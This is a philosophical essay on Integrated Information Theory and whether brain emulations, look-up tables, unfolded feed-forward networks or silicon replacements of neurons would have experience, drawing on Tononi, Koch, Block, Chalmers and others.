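A brain emulation reproduces what each neuron does, including feedback, as well as the brain's behaviour. Tononi and Koch nevertheless deny that it would be conscious as we are. They say that a brain is real and a simulated brain only virtual, just as a computer that simulates a giant star does not bend space-time around itself. Functionalists reject the comparison because they think experience is more like adding than like gravity, and a simulated calculator really does add. The comparison therefore illustrates IIT's view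 but does not support it.

Their other argument concerns the computer itself, which is a physical system just as a brain is. To find out whether it is conscious, one has to look for complexes among its physical parts, such as transistors. Each transistor responds directly to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would divide into many tiny complexes, each lasting about one tick of the computer's clock. If so, the emulated person would have no experience, however detailed the program. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) adds that this would hold for any program, since the program does not change how many other transistors each one depends on.

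Tononi and Koch are right to say "We suspect", because they did not calculate anything for a computer. They are less careful in their abstract, where they state that digital computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing".

Sparse connections alone are also a weak reason to think a system would break into fragments. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that IIT makes certain simple networks of logic gates highly conscious. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he reports that Tononi accepted this conclusion and went further, agreeing that even a flat square grid of XOR gates, which switch on when exactly one of their two inputs is on, would be conscious. Aaronson estimates that the grid's Φ grows without limit, roughly as the square root of the number of gates, whereas the same gates in a single line would have a tiny Φ however many there were.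 But each gate in the grid connects only to its neighbours, so if sparse connections were enough to fragment a system, the grid would break up too.

The overall layout must therefore matter more than the number of connections per element. When two large groups communicate only through a narrow bridge, the weakest point by this measure is the bridge. A conventional computer has roughly this kind of bridge between its memory and its processor. This is a better reason to expect the computer to break up into smaller systems, but how far it would break up has to be calculated.

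### Four logic gates and the computer that simulates them

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised 2025), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues did the calculation for systems small enough to analyse. They designed a basic computer of 117 logic gates to simulate a system of four logic gates that influence one another. Like nearly all modern computers, the 117-gate computer is a *stored-program* computer, which keeps its instructions in memory and can simulate something else when someone loads a different program. The simulation was exact, and the two systems were fully functionally equivalent.

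Findlay and colleagues then applied IIT to the hardware of both systems. The four gates form a complex, but the computer as a whole does not; it breaks into smaller complexes. According to IIT, the two therefore differ in their experience, although one does everything the other does. The difference did not depend on what the simulated gates were doing, as one would expect, since IIT's measure depends on how the hardware's parts affect one another and not on what their states represent.

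A single counterexample refutes a universal claim, so the result shows that IIT is incompatible with *computational functionalism*, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Extending the result from four gates to a brain is less secure. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour without replicating our experience, "possibly even" if it did so by simulating our neurons. This is weaker than what Tononi and Koch said ten years earlier, because it allows that some computer emulating a brain might contain a large complex.

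Four of the same researchers are just as cautious in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025). They hold that no computer is conscious because of the functions it performs, however complex, but that whether one could be conscious because of its physical cause-effect power "remains to be studied". IIT's proponents are therefore certain that running an emulation would not by itself produce a mind, but less certain that a computer running one would have no mind.

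### Architecture, not silicon

Some physicalists would deny that a silicon brain has experience because it has no living nerve cells. IIT gives no such reason, since it does not consider what a system's elements are made of. According to *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the theory, Tononi and Koch have claimed that a *neuromorphic* device, meaning electronics with connections and dynamics like the brain's, would be conscious. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* accordingly treats IIT as an alternative to both computational functionalism and the view that consciousness needs a living body.

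IIT and Chalmers's view can differ about a silicon brain with one chip for each neuron. If each chip is a unit in IIT's sense, and if no finer or coarser grain has a higher φs, the silicon brain has the same transition probability matrix as the original and therefore the same experience. Chalmers would agree. But Albantakis and colleagues require each unit to be irreducible, with higher integrated information than any subset of its parts. A chip that is itself a small conventional computer might not meet this requirement, because it might divide into smaller parts. The silicon brain would then not have neuron-sized units, even though its chips sent one another exactly the signals that neurons do. Under IIT, whether such a brain is conscious can therefore depend on what is inside its chips.

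A further difficulty arises if the people of China each do the job of one neuron. Each person already has a conscious brain, and the theory doesn't allow complexes to overlap. If the nation's φs were lower than that of each person's brain, only the people would be conscious. If it were higher, the nation would be conscious and the people would lose consciousness while they did this. Tononi and Koch use this rule to argue that the United States has no mind of its own. They say that two people in conversation form an integrated system, but a far less integrated one than either person's brain.

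Some theorists who do not use Φ also deny that matching behaviour is enough for experience. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes that a machine shares the relevant organisation of a conscious brain only if the parts that carry the organisation actually produce the machine's states. A look-up table fails this test, as it would under IIT. A stored-program computer may pass, because the test considers the organisation of the running program as well as that of the hardware. IIT's more distinctive claim is that the program's organisation is irrelevant unless the hardware has it too.

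### Does the identity leave room for classic zombies?

IIT's identity claim seems to exclude classic zombies, since a physical copy of a person in the same surroundings would share the person's causal structure. But Tononi and Koch also suggest a weaker claim when they write that "we happen to find ourselves" in a universe where certain causal systems have experience as an elementary property. They compare asking why this is so, or whether we can imagine a universe where it is not, to asking why our universe obeys quantum mechanics, or whether we can imagine one that does not.

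The comparison seems intended to set the question aside, but most philosophers think there are possible worlds without quantum mechanics, such as one that obeys Newton's laws exactly. If the link between experience and causal structure is like quantum mechanics in this respect, there are also possible worlds that contain our causal structures without any experience. IIT would then be compatible with classic zombies, and its central claim would be one of Chalmers's psychophysical laws.

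An identity, such as that of water with H₂O, can't vary from world to world in this way. The theory's identity claim is the better guide to its meaning, since Tononi and Koch make it central and mention quantum mechanics only in passing. Albantakis and colleagues also say that they don't mean a correspondence between two separate things. On this reading, classic zombies are impossible even if they are conceivable, like gold with atomic number 78.

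The axioms of integrated information theory do not make classic zombies inconceivable. Albantakis and colleagues argue that the postulates are sufficient for consciousness because an experience has no essential properties beyond those in the axioms. This shows at most that we need no further postulates to account for an experience once there is one, not that whatever satisfies the postulates has an experience. A classic zombie is by definition a being that satisfies them all and has no experience. So the theory's identity between experience and cause-effect structure has to be justified by what it explains, and Chalmers's complaint about unexplained identities applies here too.

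IIT offers more than the bare statement that pain is a brain state. For example, a grid of elements that interact with their neighbours has a cause-effect structure whose overlaps match those between regions of the visual field, and IIT's proponents use this to explain why visual space feels extended. If similar matches held for colour and pain, they would explain why a given structure goes with one experience rather than another, but not why it goes with any experience at all.

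IIT also rules out the zombies that Russell's followers allow, which match us in everything physics describes but differ in their intrinsic nature. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) deny that matter has any such intrinsic nature. They hold that physical existence is nothing more than cause-effect power, even for mass and charge. A being with all of our cause-effect power would therefore match us completely, and so would have our experience.

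However, IIT does allow an exact copy of a *brain* to lack its own experience if its surroundings differ. Tononi and Koch imagine gradually weakening the 200 million fibres that join the two halves of a brain. They predict that at some point, a minimal further change would split one experience into two. The left half would then gain a separate experience, although hardly anything inside it had changed. Similarly, a perfect copy of someone's brain would lose its own experience if an engineer wired it into a larger system with a higher φs. The copy would not be a classic zombie, because a copy of the whole world would include the brain's surroundings.

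The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch objects that this dependence on external matter contradicts the axiom of intrinsicality. Barrett and colleagues reply that the axiom only makes consciousness independent of an observer's point of view, and still allows its surroundings to affect it. Their reply makes the axioms consistent, but the dependence remains hard to believe.

### From models to real machines

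In 2024 Chalmers asked why a conventional chip should have no large complex at any grain. Findlay and colleagues' example does not settle this for a real chip, whose elements might be groups of thousands of transistors observed over thousands of clock ticks. To be sure that a computer contains no large complex, one would have to rule out every way of grouping its parts. Ten elements can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways and twenty in more than fifty trillion, while a modern processor has billions of transistors.

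IIT's proponents can answer that most groupings do not qualify, because each group must itself be irreducible. An emulated neuron may consist of numbers stored in distant parts of memory, which hardly affect one another except when the processor fetches them. It would probably not count as a unit, and if the emulated neurons are not units, they cannot form a complex together. The argument is plausible, but nobody has proved it for real processors.

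Barrett and colleagues raise a deeper objection. They point out that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system, and argue that it is not even well defined for real systems. The formulas need the probability of each next state given only the present state, but in many descriptions of real things that probability also depends on the past. Suppose a neuron is described only as firing or silent. A silent neuron that fired a moment ago is less likely to fire next than one that has long been silent, so its present state does not determine the probability. Since IIT has to compare φs across all possible grains, a single grain of this kind is enough to leave the comparison undefined.

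They mention two attempted repairs. One assumes that all past histories are equally likely, but the result does not always converge as the histories extend further back. The other uses whole future trajectories in place of the next state, but still leaves some required probabilities unspecified. IIT also assumes that all states are equally likely, which makes no sense for a continuous quantity without fixed limits, and many physical quantities, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, vary continuously.

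The problem affects brains as much as computers. Tononi and Koch contrast a brain's high Φ with a computer's low one, but the theory does not yet define either value. Researchers have measured related quantities in people, such as the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse applied to the head, which is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Barrett and colleagues call such measures *proxies* for Φ rather than approximations, because an approximation needs a well-defined quantity to approximate and a limit on the error.

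They also distinguish a weak version of IIT, which looks for measurable correlates of consciousness in particular situations, from the strong version, which identifies experience with the theory's quantities in all cases. The magnetic-pulse experiments support both equally well, but only the strong version implies anything about zombies.

The prediction about feed-forward networks is the safer of the two, since it depends on the direction of the connections and not on the value of Φ. But this holds only if the connections run one way. In a real circuit, each component draws some current from the one that drives it, so a little influence also travels backwards. IIT's proponents would have to show that, at the relevant grain, this influence does not make the circuit a single complex with more than a trace of experience.

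Barrett and colleagues take no view on whether anyone can repair the mathematics. They suggest that a version of IIT compatible with modern physics would describe continuous fields, above all the electromagnetic field, instead of separate elements that switch on and off. We would then have to analyse the field inside the computer to find out whether an emulated person was conscious. Nobody has worked out whether that field would break up as Tononi and Koch suspect the transistors do.

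## Could a duplicate without experience be built?

According to IIT, several kinds of machine that would behave as we do would have no experience, or almost none. Whether such machines could exist in our world is a separate question. Answering it takes mostly arithmetic and doesn't require accepting IIT.

### A table of every conversation

Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gives the fullest account of his look-up table. Typing speed is limited, so there are only finitely many possible hour-long typed conversations. Block imagines a team of programmers who list them all and keep those in which one party talks sense throughout. To settle on a personality, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. Block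 concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since any clever pun it makes was thought of beforehand by one of the programmers.

He thinks the idea extends to a whole robot. Sense organs can distinguish only finitely many stimuli in a finite time, so the programmers could catalogue sights and sounds in the same way as sentences.

Suppose people talk at 150 words a minute, or 9,000 words an hour, and each word is as hard to predict from the previous ones as the result of ten coin tosses. In the language of information theory, each word then carries ten bits, and an hour's talk carries 90,000. The number of different hours is

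2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁷⁰⁰⁰

against some 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The figure of ten bits is rough, but a better one would not rescue the table. At one bit per word, which is implausibly low, there would still be about 10²⁷⁰⁰ conversations. The programmers could also leave Aunt Bertha's own words out of the index, since her replies follow from what the other person says, but if she does half the talking that only halves the exponent. With ten bits a word and one entry on every atom, the observable universe would get the machine through about 27 words, or some ten seconds of talk.

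In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott reaches a similar result for typed conversation. He limits the interrogator to 500 characters at a time, drawn mostly from the 10,000 most common words, and still finds about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. The observable universe contains only about 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes, cubes whose sides are the smallest length at which physicists expect the ordinary idea of distance to make sense. The entries for one turn would therefore not fit in the universe even if each took up only one of these cubes. A table for a conversation of about fifty exchanges would need more than 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries.

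Block knew about this problem and thought it did not matter. He was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a counterexample in any possible world refutes a definition. But such a counterexample need not be a zombie that the laws of nature allow. He added that those laws might allow the table. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, a given space can store an unlimited amount, and tapes the size of a human head might hold every conversation.

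Physics now counts against this suggestion. In the same year as Block's paper, Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region of a given size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information, and most physicists now accept some limit of this kind. If the limit is real, the table would be too large to reply in time, because no signal can travel faster than light. Even with one entry packed into each Planck volume, light would need more than 10⁴⁴⁰⁰ years to cross the smaller version, which has 10¹³⁵⁰⁰ entries. A table that can keep up its end of an hour's conversation is therefore nomologically impossible unless Block is right about divisible matter.

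Block also hoped to shrink the table with tricks, such as restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or letting Aunt Bertha lose track and ramble. The smaller vocabulary would shrink the table less than one might expect, because 850 words would still carry 9.7 bits each if any word could follow any other. Block concedes that the tricks only postpone the explosion in the table's size. McDermott objects to the whole strategy. Suppose the interrogator says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for his name. A program that stores and retrieves the name needs far fewer entries than a table with a separate branch for every name, but it has begun to process information, and nobody has shown that a program built from enough such tricks would be as mindless as the table.

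McDermott also asks where the table's entries would come from. If actors worked out what Aunt Bertha would say in each conversation, the table would be a recording of the actors' thoughts. If instead someone wrote a program that models her mind and converted it into a table by mechanical rules, he argues, we couldn't rule out that the table has whatever mental states the program had. IIT's proponents would reject this inference because the conversion discards the program's causal structure, and because they already deny that running the program is enough for experience. Either way, the table is precisely defined mathematically but almost certainly can't exist in our world.

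### A copy of the brain for every millisecond

A loop lets the same parts of a network do a job repeatedly. Giving each repetition its own parts removes the loop. This is the simplest kind of unfolding. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020), a review of feedback in vision, calls it unrolling the network in space.

Start from Chalmers's description of a system, with one rule for each component. Build a complete set of components for every time step. Each component in the set for step 6 takes its signals from the set for step 5 and applies the original rule. The set for step 6 then goes through exactly what the original network went through at step 6, and no signal ever travels back. A network of n components that runs for T steps becomes a feed-forward network of

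n × (T + 1)

components, where the extra set holds the starting state.

Because the input in a conversation arrives over the whole hour, the microphone has to feed every set, and each set has to respond to it only at its own step. A switching signal that moves down the chain, one set per step, can ensure this without any feedback.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that every recurrent network (one with feedback) has a feed-forward twin with zero integrated information (φ) and the same input-output behaviour at any chosen time. In one example, a recurrent network of four noisy units responds to whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. Its φ is 0.28 bits and its twin's is zero, yet at the step when the output appears, both networks give every output with exactly the same probability.

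If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons is one component and each step lasts a millisecond, the unfolded brain needs about 3 × 10¹⁷ units for an hour (3.6 million steps) and about 2 × 10²³ for a life of 80 years (2.5 × 10¹² steps). Each extra hour adds about 3 × 10¹⁷ units to the unfolded brain but multiplies the size of the look-up table by 10²⁷⁰⁰⁰.

If each set weighed as much as a brain, about 1.4 kilograms, an hour's worth would weigh 5,000 tonnes and a lifetime's worth 3.5 billion tonnes, or about two years of the world's steel production. At the density of water, a lifetime's worth would fill a cube with sides of about a kilometre and a half. Light crosses that distance in a few microseconds, so the sets could exchange signals well within a millisecond. Neither the laws of nature nor the supply of matter rules this out.

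Unlike the table, the unfolded brain has a counterpart for every firing of every neuron in the original, with the same causes and effects. The only change is that a different piece of matter carries each neuron's next state. Anyone who accepts IIT's conclusion that this machine has no experience has to accept that reusing the same matter makes the difference between a person and a zombie.

Many discussions of unfolding, including *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019), rely instead on theorems showing that a feed-forward network can approximate any network with feedback. These theorems give no useful limit on how many units the approximation takes. For an arbitrary function, the number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and an hour of sights and sounds has a great many inputs, so such a network might be no more buildable than Block's table. Copying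 a brain step by step avoids the problem because a brain does not compute an arbitrary function. A network of known size already produces the brain's behaviour, and the copies need only repeat what that network does.

Doerig and colleagues call unfolded brains impractical and expect that nobody will ever see one. They suggest a smaller operation, in which surgeons replace only the brain's sound-processing areas with a feed-forward implant. If those areas weighed ten grams, the copies needed for one hour would still weigh 36 tonnes, and the patient would have to stay connected to the warehouse that held them.

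### What the unfolding idealises

The calculation treats a neuron as a component whose present state and inputs fix the probabilities of its next state. If neuroscientists found that they needed steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the totals would rise tenfold. Including learning also raises the totals, because the strengths of the brain's connections, or synapses, change with experience. Each set then has to pass on the strength of every synapse as well as the activity of every neuron. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and counting each as a unit brings the totals to about 4 × 10²⁰ for an hour and 3 × 10²⁶ for a lifetime. These totals are a thousand times larger than those without learning, but they still grow in proportion to time.

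A chain of living neurons would not be strictly feed-forward, because each neuron's next state depends on its current one. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that, for this reason, simulating even a feed-forward arrangement of biological neurons requires a loop from each neuron to itself. The builders would need parts that retain no state from one step to the next, and, as with any real circuit, they would have to keep the influence that leaks backwards very small.

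The most serious limitation is that the unfolded brain stops after its last set has run. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) makes the general point that matching a recurrent network for an unlimited time would require an infinitely deep feed-forward one. Joining the last set to the first would remove the limit, but it would also create the loop that the construction is meant to avoid.

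Block faced the same complaint about his table, and his answer works better here than it did for the table. He points out that people have limits too. No human being could take part in a conversation that lasted five hundred years, so a machine that lasts as long as a person does has every capacity for conversation that the person has. A critic could say that a person would go on for ever if nothing wore out, while the machine has its end built in. Block replies that even a deathless person might fill up her memory, and that idealising such limits away requires describing her inner mechanisms. That concession would matter to a behaviourist, but IIT's proponents can accept it because they already think that inner mechanisms determine whether a system has experience.

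Engineers routinely unroll recurrent networks to train them, but only in the program. The chip that runs the program reuses the same circuits for every step, and under IIT only the chip matters, so this does not produce an unfolded machine. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that feedback saves space in brains because the same hardware can be used many times, and this is also true of computers. An unfolded machine loses that saving because it needs separate circuits for each step.

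### The same number of parts, wired differently

Someone might suspect that IIT really measures efficiency, since the unfolded copy is always much bigger than the original. To remove this difference in size, Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, looked for a feed-forward circuit with exactly as many parts as the original.

Their simplest case is a pair of logic gates that each read both gates' states. The AND gate turns on if both are on, and the OR gate turns on if at least one is on. The feed-forward counterpart has a COPY gate, which reads and repeats only its own state, and an OR gate that reads both. In the table, 10 means the first gate is on and the second is off.

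| State now | Next state of AND/OR | Next state of COPY/OR |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

In each circuit, three states do not change and the fourth leads to one of those three. Swapping the labels 01 and 11 in the AND/OR circuit makes its transitions identical to those of COPY/OR, so the two circuits have the same *state-transition diagram*, the map of which state of the whole system follows which. Under the 2014 version of IIT that Hanson and Walker used, Φ is above zero for AND/OR but zero for COPY/OR. They conclude that Φ depends on arbitrary labels, and that any acceptable measure of consciousness should give the same value to any two systems with the same diagram.

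The new labels are less arbitrary than this suggests. The COPY gate is on exactly when the AND gate and the OR gate are in different states, so its state corresponds to a fact about both original gates together and to nothing in either one alone. IIT's proponents can therefore reply that the wiring has changed, which renaming could not bring about. Albantakis and colleagues hold that we find out what exists physically by manipulating the smallest units we can and seeing what happens. In the original circuit, switching the OR gate off while the AND gate is on turns the AND gate off at the next step. In the other circuit, nothing done to the OR gate affects the COPY gate.

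The two circuits are not functional duplicates in Chalmers's sense either, because no pairing of the gates makes their rules match. So a functionalist who follows Chalmers doesn't have to accept Hanson and Walker's requirement. Their examples also have no input from outside. They argue that, as a result, nothing in the environment favours one labelling over another, but a brain has to drive particular muscles. To move a muscle that the AND gate used to control, COPY/OR would need an extra gate to compute what the AND gate's output would have been.

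Hanson and Walker acknowledge that IIT defines a system by its implementation. They object that nobody could test whether two systems with the same diagram differ in experience, so the difference can only be accepted as an axiom. That is a fair complaint about evidence, but it does not show that a difference in wiring is only a difference in labels.

### What version 4.0 makes of the small circuits

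Under version 4.0 of IIT, the feed-forward circuit that Hanson and Walker use as their simplest example of a zombie contains at least one minimal conscious system. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023) describes the theory's simplest conscious system as a *monad*, a single unit that feeds into itself. The COPY gate in the circuit is such a unit. Cutting its loop lowers the probability of its next state from 1 to 1/2, and the loss is 1 × log₂ 2, or one ibit.

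In the supposedly conscious circuit, each gate reads itself, so the AND gate stays off once it is off and the OR gate stays on once it is on, whatever the other gate does. The AND gate is off in states 00 and 01, and the OR gate is on in 11, so in each of these states we can cut one of the two connections between the gates and lose nothing. The pair's φs is therefore zero. The circuit never reaches the remaining state, 10, unless someone sets it there. By the current rules, neither pair of gates forms a single complex.

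Hanson and Walker's other example does not have this weakness. It consists of an XOR gate and two XNOR gates, which turn on when their inputs are the same. Changing one input to either kind of gate always changes its output, so if each gate reads the other two, every connection matters and the three gates together have a φs above zero. The feed-forward counterpart has a NOT gate that reads itself, a COPY gate that reads itself and a second COPY gate that reads the first. It contains two monads and nothing larger. The contrast Hanson and Walker wanted is still there, but it is now between an integrated whole and two single units.

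Most systems probably have no counterpart of the same size. The method requires splitting the system's states into two equal groups so that the members of each group always move to the same group, then splitting those groups in the same way until each contains one state. Hanson and Walker know of no way to tell in advance whether a system allows this. A pair of on/off elements that cycles through three of its four states and stays put in the fourth doesn't allow it, because however we divide the four states into two pairs, the members of some pair will move to different pairs at the next step.

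For such cases Hanson and Walker rely on a theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which supplies a one-way arrangement but requires extra states. If the parts are on/off elements that each read only themselves and earlier elements, adding an element to the chain either leaves the period of its cycle unchanged or doubles it. The period is therefore always a power of two, so no such chain, however long, can stay in step indefinitely with a system that repeats every three steps. The theorem avoids this limit by allowing building blocks with more than two states. But a three-state block that drives its own cycle is still a unit that feeds into itself, and building it from ordinary on/off gates brings back the feedback between parts.

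A brain would have to pass the splitting test 86 billion times, and for every possible input. Hanson and Walker acknowledge that sufficiently complex computations need feedback at this size. Anyone can build their small circuits on a workbench, so the laws of nature allow them, but these circuits duplicate only each other. There is no reason to think a person has a feed-forward duplicate with the same number of parts, even as a mathematical object.

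### A program that copies the neurons

In reply to the charge that his table was too large, Block described another kind of machine, which starts from the positions and velocities of all the particles in someone's body and computes how they will move, including those in the typing fingers. He thought it would not be intelligent, because it would be calculating the paths of particles and not doing philosophy. He doubted that any computer could manage the calculation, but thought a machine that simulated the person's neurons was closer to being possible.

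This construction, an emulation, avoids the difficulties of the others. It keeps the feedback and solves the same equations repeatedly on the same hardware, so it needs no separate copy for each time step, and a ten-year conversation takes no more machinery than an hour-long one. Storing one number for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes a few hundred terabytes, which an ordinary data centre has. If each synapse receives a signal about once a second, the computer has to handle around 10¹⁴ signals a second, and the largest supercomputers perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second. A more detailed model of each neuron would need far more computation, but none of these requirements comes near a limit set by physics.

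The obstacle is finding out what to emulate. Biologists completed a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but researchers have since simulated only parts of what the worm does. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. Another team used this wiring in a simplified model of almost the whole brain, and correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. A person has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly.

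The maps cover much less of mammal brains. In 2025 researchers published the wiring of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain has a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres. Some groups have simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, but they did not trace the connections neuron by neuron from anyone's brain, so the simulations do not emulate a person.

More mapping would not be enough by itself. Researchers map wiring by cutting dead tissue into extremely thin slices and photographing them under an electron microscope. The pictures show which neurons touch, but they give only indirect evidence of how strongly one neuron affects another and little information about the chemistry that changes those effects from moment to moment. The worm's wiring has been available for forty years, but that has not been enough to emulate the worm. Nobody has emulated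 a person, and nothing suggests that anyone is close to doing so.

But a behavioural duplicate doesn't have to copy neurons. Block thought a machine that simulated someone's psychology was even more likely to be possible than one that simulated her nerve cells. Programs trained on human writing already produce many of the outward signs of a mind, and He and colleagues treat this as a reason why behaviour is poor evidence of consciousness. These programs imitate people in general. A behavioural duplicate of a particular person would have to answer every question as she would, which is a far stricter standard than passing for human.

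### Which zombies the laws allow

The table compares the constructions for a human being. The sizes for the unfolded brain leave learning out.

| Construction | Size for an hour | Cost of a second hour | Could it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | 10²⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries | Multiplies the size by 10²⁷⁰⁰⁰ | Only as a mathematical object, unless matter can store unlimited information |
| Unfolded brain | 3 × 10¹⁷ units | Adds 3 × 10¹⁷ units | Yes, though it would be absurdly expensive |
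| Feed-forward circuit with as many units as the brain | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ units | Nothing | Probably not, even as a mathematical object |
| Emulation on a conventional computer | Memory for at least 10¹⁴ synapses | Nothing | Yes, if researchers can measure a brain well enough |

The unfolded brain and the emulation are therefore the two duplicates that matter for IIT. If IIT is true and the unfolded brain's parts really pass signals only one way, it has only specks of experience. But building one would take billions of tonnes of material, and nobody has a reason to do it. Someone might actually build the emulation, but what IIT implies about it is less certain, because nobody has calculated how a real computer's hardware divides into complexes.

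The laws of nature allow the unfolded brain, so IIT is committed to lawful zombies even without the emulation, and even if nobody builds anything. Proponents of IIT could escape this commitment by arguing that no real components pass signals strictly one way. But they would then have to show that the remaining backward influence produces a mind like ours, and by their own measure a faint influence would give only slight integration.

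## Would experience fade if neurons were replaced one by one?

According to IIT, an emulation of a brain would probably have almost no experience. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance implies that the emulation would have the same experience as the original brain, if its simulated neurons count as components. Chalmers defends the principle by arguing from the gradual replacement of neurons.

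Chalmers doubts that intuitions can settle the dispute. Many people find it bizarre that the people of China, or a set of water-pipes, could have a mind if organised like a brain, but he thinks it is just as bizarre that 10¹¹ neurons have one. So he imagines turning a conscious person into the disputed duplicate in small steps, and asks what would happen to the person's experience along the way.

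### Fading qualia

Suppose the laws of nature allow a functional duplicate of some conscious person that has no experience because it is made of silicon chips. Surgeons could then turn the person into the duplicate one neuron at a time. They replace the first neuron with a chip that does the same job. Tiny converters turn electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. When the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can signal to each other directly. The surgeons continue until no neurons are left. The functional organisation is the same at every stage, so the patient's behaviour never changes.

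The argument then runs as follows:

1. The laws of nature allow a functional duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience.
2. If so, they also allow a series of systems leading from the person to the duplicate, in which each differs from the next by one neuron and all have the same functional organisation.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes at a single step or fades.
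4. A loss at a single step is very implausible.
5. Fading is very implausible too.
6. So the laws of nature probably don't allow such a duplicate.

In support of the fourth premise, Chalmers points out that if replacing one neuron could end a vivid experience, surgeons could switch the experience on and off by swapping the neuron and its chip back and forth. They could repeat the procedure inside the neuron until the experience depended on a few molecules. No point in the series seems a natural place for the loss. In every fundamental law we know, one quantity depends continuously on another. In some physical systems a small cause has a large effect, but even there the affected quantity passes through the values in between.

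If experience fades instead, someone halfway through the series has only faint experience. Chalmers calls him Joe and puts him at a basketball game. The players wear bright red and yellow, but Joe sees a tepid pink and a murky brown. The shouting crowd sounds to him like a distant rumble, and where the original person has a throbbing headache, Joe has a mild twinge. Yet he exclaims at the bright uniforms and complains about the noise, because he has the same functional organisation as someone who experiences them vividly. Joe is conscious and thinks clearly, but he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and has no way of finding out. When experience fades in ordinary life, as it does when we fall asleep, our abilities fade too, but Joe can still tell apart shades of red that look the same to him.

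John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises as the chips spread that he is going blind. He wants to say so, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that this patient has acquired a new belief, and that unless minds are independent of brains, a new belief must change something in the brain. But the remaining neurons behave as they would have without the chips, so nothing in them could be the patient's horror.

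*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) discusses a cruder version of the gradual replacement argument as an objection to non-physicalist views of the mind. This version is an induction: replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference and leaves consciousness unchanged, so replacing every neuron one by one must leave it unchanged too. The argument is weak because the same reasoning would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap. Chalmers accepts that many small losses could add up to a total loss, and objects only to what the stages in between would be like.

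Perhaps no chip could do a neuron's job, for instance because no computer can calculate what neurons do. In that case there could be no silicon functional duplicates for the principle to apply to. As Mogensen notes, the principle implies only that any functional duplicate would share our experience, not that one could exist.

### Dancing qualia

The fading argument doesn't rule out a silicon duplicate that sees blue where we see red. People halfway through the replacement would see something in between, and none of them would be badly wrong about their experience, because each would still experience as many distinctions, as vividly, as they reported. Chalmers therefore adds a second argument to address this case.

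Suppose that replacing a brain's neurons with chips would turn an experience of red into one of blue, and consider the stages at which chips make up 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so two neighbouring stages must have experiences that would look different to a single person who had both. Surgeons take someone at the earlier stage and install the silicon circuit that the next stage would use, leaving the neurons it would replace in place. A switch determines which of the two circuits is connected to the rest of the brain. When the patient flips it, he becomes like the person at the later stage, and his experience of the apple on his desk changes from red to another colour. When he flips it back, the experience is red again. He notices neither change, even if he is paying full attention, because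 his functional organisation is exactly what it would have been if he hadn't touched the switch.

The circuit has to be small because, if the switch replaced half the brain, someone could say that it created a new person, who had no earlier colour to compare. The same set-up also works against duplicates with no experience at all. Somewhere between a normal brain and such a duplicate, there must be neighbouring stages that differ noticeably, and the switch would take the patient from vivid to dull experience and back.

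Chalmers adds that if the brain's material mattered, our experiences might be shifting all the time, because the molecules in our neurons keep changing. He thinks functional organisation is the only principled way to separate changes that affect experience from those that don't. But IIT's proponents offer another principled criterion. On their view, a change matters if it alters the brain's cause-effect structure, and replacing a molecule with another of the same kind does not.

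Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects the dancing argument. He thinks it is not at all absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience if the front of the brain receives exactly the same input from the back before and after the switch. A commenter on his post defended Chalmers, noting that he grants the logical possibility of unnoticed changes and claims only a weaker kind of absurdity. That is true, but Schwitzgebel's account of how introspection works gives the failure to notice an ordinary explanation. In 1995 Chalmers thought dancing qualia far harder to accept than fading qualia, but according to Mogensen, he now considers the fading argument stronger.

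### A conclusion about our laws

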